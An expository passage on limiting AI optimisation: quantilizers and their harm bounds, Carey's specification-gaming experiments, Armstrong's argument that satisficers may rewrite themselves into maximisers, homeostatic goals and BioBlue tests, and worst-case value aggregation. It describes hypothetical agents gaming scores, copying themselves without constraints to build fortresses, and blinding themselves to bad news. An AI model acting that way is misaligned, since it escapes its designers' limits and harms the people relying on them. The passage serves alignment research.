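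In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose people would choose one of the ten extreme plans with a total probability of 0.001%. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of human-like choices would then pick an extreme plan at most 0.01% of the time, a thousandth as often as the satisficer.

This limit follows from the definition. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, and let $q$ be the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Discarding the other actions leaves a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides by $q$ to make the probabilities add up to one again. An action inside the top fraction therefore has a probability of $D(a)/q$. An action at the cut-off may have less, and a discarded action has none. For every action,

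$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If each action also has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

A quantilizer that takes the top 10% has at most ten times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and one that takes the top 1% has at most a hundred times. This limit holds for any score, and designers do not need to know which actions are dangerous. That suits a cluster concept, because people can often recognise normal conditions without being able to say what would go wrong outside them.

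The base distribution matters more than the fraction. If the base distribution gave all 1,000 plans equal probability, the top 10% would be the same 100 plans that the satisficer accepted, and the quantilizer would also pick an extreme plan 10% of the time. The list in the essay on retargetable agents accordingly includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

No method has a better guarantee than the quantilizer in the same setting. If a method makes some action $t$ times as likely as it is in the base distribution, then in the worst case that action carries all the hidden harm, and the expected harm is also multiplied by $t$. Among methods with the same limit on $t$, the quantilizer gets the highest score because it puts as much probability on the best-scoring actions as the limit allows. A rule that always picks the action with the best combination of score and human-likeness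 has no comparable protection, because it could raise an action's probability from almost zero to one.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tests these assumptions. Carey divides true performance into the score $U$, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden part $I$, which they left out. People's own behaviour is assumed to lose no more than $k$ on the hidden part, on average. If the hidden part can only be zero or negative, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

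$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

The best fraction therefore depends on how costly ordinary human behaviour already is. The scores in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Average score | Guarantee if $k = 1$ | Guarantee if $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 50 | 49 | 49.9 |
| Top 10% | 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Top 1% | 95 | −5 | 85 |
| Top 0.1% | 99 | −901 | −1 |

A designer who thought $k$ was 0.1 when it was really 1 would choose the top 1%, and the guarantee would fall below that of plain imitation.

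For cluster concepts, it is a strong assumption that the hidden part is never positive. Suppose the score counts only pleasure, and people's ordinary choices include dull evenings spent looking after a friend, which have a hidden benefit. A quantilizer that ranks choices by pleasure may discard nearly all of those evenings, even though it keeps only choices that people make. If hidden benefits can be as large as $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1/q - 1)c$. With $k = 1$ and $c = 5$, the guarantee for the top 10% drops from 70 to 25, well below the 49 for imitation.

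Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximising the score gives the best guarantee. Maximising can make sense then because the designers know the worst that can happen.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks where agents could exploit the score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but its score depended on how far right it was, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but scored points for leaning, so it leaned and fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and earned points.

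The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each task, and they outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving and pinball. This was the reverse of what the theory suggested, since pinball was the only task in which the hidden part could not be positive. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of building one than about the theorem.

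Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI's announcement acknowledges. If a system takes the top 10% at each of five steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^5$ times as likely as it is among people. A disastrous sequence that people would follow 0.001% of the time could then become certain. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but requires a base distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, under an assumption about how costs at different steps combine. The operators can also weaken the guarantee. If they discard dull plans and keep only one in a hundred of the system's plans, they may make an extreme plan another hundred times more likely.

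The limit on harm also limits benefit. A quantilizer that takes the top 10% can make a brilliant plan at most ten times as likely as it is among people. If a cure for a disease requires a plan that people would find once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer will almost certainly miss it too.

### When a satisficer makes a maximiser

Even a satisficer with a sensible threshold may not stay one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level and that can rewrite its own code. Unless others specifically punish maximisers,

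$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

Unlike a maximiser, a satisficer doesn't always take the action with the highest expected utility. If reaching its threshold requires a complicated plan and rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer can meet its goal by becoming a maximiser and leaving the rest to its new self.

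A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse it and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine. She therefore has a reason to turn herself into a maximiser before the show begins.

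Sally could avoid this by committing to a whole strategy in advance. Refusing nine and taking ten meets her target without any rewriting. Armstrong accepts this but notes that she then acts like a maximiser in this game.

The inequality by itself shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. If Sally's target were eight, she would already have met it, and nothing in her goal would favour rewriting herself over doing nothing. Her action would depend on how she chose among acceptable options. Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers is therefore too strong for agents with easy targets. But designers want AI systems for tasks that are not already done, and the argument is stronger for those tasks.

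Putting the limit inside the utility function changes the result. If paperclips beyond nine are worth nothing to Sally, she values nine and ten equally, expects 8.5 either way and gains nothing by changing. A chance of $10^{-100}$ of getting $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it would satisfy Armstrong's agent, but it is almost worthless to an agent that cares about only nine. Simon's original procedure would also rule out this gamble, because it requires an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

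An agent with a limited utility function is still a maximiser. It may keep counting its nine paperclips, or build defences around them, to raise the probability that it has nine. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever does not solve the problem. Armstrong points out that such an agent might blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that bad news could not lower its estimate.

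A satisfied agent can also cause harm through machines it has built, even if the agent itself never changes. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that an agent might build maximising machines to gather resources, stop caring once it had enough, and leave them running.

Quantilizers have some protection against this because, according to MIRI's announcement, building a maximiser can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people hand a decision to an unrestricted maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer taking the top 10% does so at most once in 100,000. The protection weakens if people get used to handing decisions to very capable AI systems, because delegation is then part of normal behaviour.

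### Targets and diminishing returns

Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, would change the goals themselves. The agent has several objectives, each with a target, and loses points for having too much as well as too little. If $x_i$ is the current level of an objective, $t_i$ its target and $w_i$ its importance, a simple version is

$$U = -\sum_i w_i (x_i - t_i)^2$$

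Because the formula squares each gap, missing one target by four units loses 16 points, while missing four targets by one unit each loses only 4. The agent therefore works on whichever need is furthest from its target, and can stop once it has met every target.

Suppose friendship and pleasure each have a target of 8 and equal importance. An ordinary life with 8 of each scores 0, and one with 2 of each scores −72. A life on the bliss drug, with no friendship and 100 units of pleasure, scores −8,528. The target formula therefore ranks the drugged life last, although a sum of the two features would rank it first. A learner using the formula does not need to have seen such a life to get this right.

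But the formula also gives −32 to a life with 12 units of each, although many people would prefer it to a life with 8. Too much food or heat is harmful, but it is less clear that anyone can have too much friendship or knowledge. Pihlakas recognises that some objectives have no natural upper limit and proposes concave utilities for these, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before.

Concavity alone does not always rule out the drugged life. If each feature has a utility of $\log(1 + x)$, the ordinary life with 8 of each scores about 4.39, while the drugged life scores about 4.62. Using $\log x$ instead rules out the drugged life, because its score falls without limit as friendship approaches zero. The two functions are nearly parallel at high values, so a learner that had only seen people with plenty of friends could easily confuse them.

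Setting a target for each feature also does not guarantee that the life as a whole is normal. A system could meet the friendship target with chatbots that imitate friends, if its measure of friendship did not distinguish them from real ones. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts with the still simpler goal of making the expected value of some variable equal a target. An even chance of 0 or 16 has an expected value of 8, so a target of 8 does not by itself rule out a gamble between misery and excess.

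Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models can follow goals of this kind. In simulations called BioBlue, models had to manage a renewable resource, keep one or several quantities near their targets, or balance goals with diminishing returns. The models often did well for many steps and appeared to understand the task. In some runs, they then began to maximise a quantity they were supposed to keep steady, or to pursue one goal and neglect the others, and they usually did not recover. Other runs succeeded to the end. The tests date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The results show that describing a balanced goal to a model does not ensure that the model will keep to it. The tests did not compare agents trained on homeostatic goals with agents trained on ordinary ones.

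One reader raised the problem of helpers again, using the example of an AI system that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort slightly unpleasant. The system would not bother to build a fortress around the bin itself, but it could rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Other goals might not prevent this, since the original could pursue them while the copy worked.

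Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and presents homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that making a copy would still have drawbacks, because the original agent would be responsible for what its copy did, and that a fortress would use resources the agent's other objectives needed. He adds that a properly built copy would have the same balanced goals as the original. This reasonably describes a well-designed agent, but the reader asked what would stop a badly designed one. Somebody would have to include the side effects of helpers among the objectives, which is as hard as listing the side effects of the agent's own actions.

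### The worst case over several value functions

The methods so far limit how far a system goes. Another possibility is to let it go as far as it likes, provided that every plausible reading of the value approves. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay proposed collecting the value functions that fit ordinary cases, scaling them so that they roughly agree there, and choosing the strategy whose lowest expected score is highest:

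$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_i]$$

Suppose one function takes the average of friendship and pleasure and another takes the lower of the two. Both give the same score to any life with equal amounts of friendship and pleasure.

| Life | Friendship | Pleasure | Average | Lower score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, going well | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drugged bliss, no friends | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
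| Unusually good | 11 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The worst-case rule rejects the drugged life and picks the unusually good one. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 would be indifferent between the unusually good life and the ordinary one.

The rule guarantees a minimum score. If some ordinary strategy scores 8 under every function, the chosen strategy must also score at least 8 under every function, because otherwise the rule would have chosen the ordinary one. So if the right function is in the set, the result is at least as good as ordinary life. The guarantee doesn't cover a function that nobody included. If every function in the set ignores freedom, the system may choose a life without any, and a capable optimiser will find whatever errors all the functions share.

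Adding more functions makes the rule safer but also more conservative. Suppose a system can spend its resources on biological lives or on simulated ones that cost a thousandth as much. If one function values simulated lives and another gives them no value, the worst case depends only on biological lives, so the system spends everything on those. If simulated lives do count, it misses 99.9% of the possible value, whereas Armstrong's method of adding logarithms would achieve about half.

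The worst-case rule can handle cases where a simulated life might be bad, which Armstrong's method cannot. In those cases, the rule creates no simulations and devotes everything to biological lives. It suits a system that must avoid terrible mistakes, but a single pessimistic function can block every change. If moral views diverge like Alexander's train lines, so that every distant outcome is terrible according to some view, the rule keeps the system where the views still agree.

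### What settling for enough could cost

All of these methods may sacrifice something valuable. If one buyer offers $25,000 for the house and another offers $16,000 at the same time, a seller who takes the lower offer loses $9,000. An AI system that stopped at "good enough" might relieve the symptoms of a disease it could have cured.

Suppose that going beyond the threshold brings a gain of $G$ if the concept still holds and a loss of $L$ if it fails, which happens with probability $p$. Going further is then worthwhile on average if

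$$(1 - p)\,G > p\,L$$

If the possible loss $L$ is a hundred times the possible gain $G$, the system should go further only when the probability of failure $p$ is below about 1%. If they are equal, it should go further whenever $p$ is below 50%. The cluster view gives a reason to think that $p$ rises as conditions become less familiar, but it does not determine $G$ or $L$. It also makes $p$ hard to estimate, because the evidence comes from the conditions that the system would be leaving.

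People who consider the loss enormous often rely on the claim that value is fragile. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his examples, a single part of human values is missing. Without boredom, for instance, people might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument as a claim about correlation. Two slightly different value functions may agree within a small range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where they may no longer be correlated. If so, knowing that an outcome is the best possible by one function would not help predict its value by the other. Its expected value by the other function would be about that of a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless.

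Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the correlation disappears. For example, if friendship and pleasure are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, they never become uncorrelated, however far the search goes. Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, has observed that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Removing boredom completely is a different kind of error from giving it 10% too little weight.

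Carlsmith's other challenge is that the argument seems to apply to people as well. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss, or one spent in machines that simulate experiences. If small differences in values destroyed nearly all of a future's worth, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to most other people, and a person might not even trust who they would become after reading a book that changed them. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. He regards the reply that people would agree if they reflected for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

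Carlsmith also asks whether an AI system's values could saturate, meaning that more resources would add little value once it has enough. This would help most where two sets of values compete for resources. If each of two groups can get 95% of what it cares about from a tenth of the world's resources, they can share the world and both be nearly satisfied. Saturation would help less if one group valued things the other found abhorrent.

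The case for satisficing is strongest when value is moderately fragile, so that the learned concept is right about good outcomes but wrong about the very best ones. If value is very robust, a maximiser with a roughly correct concept will do well, and stopping early gives up a lot. If value is so fragile that small errors ruin even moderately good outcomes, a threshold on the learned score offers little protection, because outcomes that pass it may already be bad.

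Some goods that a cautious system gives up today may still be available later, but a ruined world may not be recoverable. This favours caution when waiting does little harm, which is not the case for someone who will die before the cure arrives. Another reader of the Slate Star Codex essay suggested extending familiar territory a little at a time, as people have done throughout the history of morality. A quantilizer could work this way if people tried its better plans and added those that turned out well to the base distribution. But if the system chooses from the top 10% of plans, each round could make a bad plan up to ten times more likely, so the process is safe only while people can still recognise and remove bad plans.
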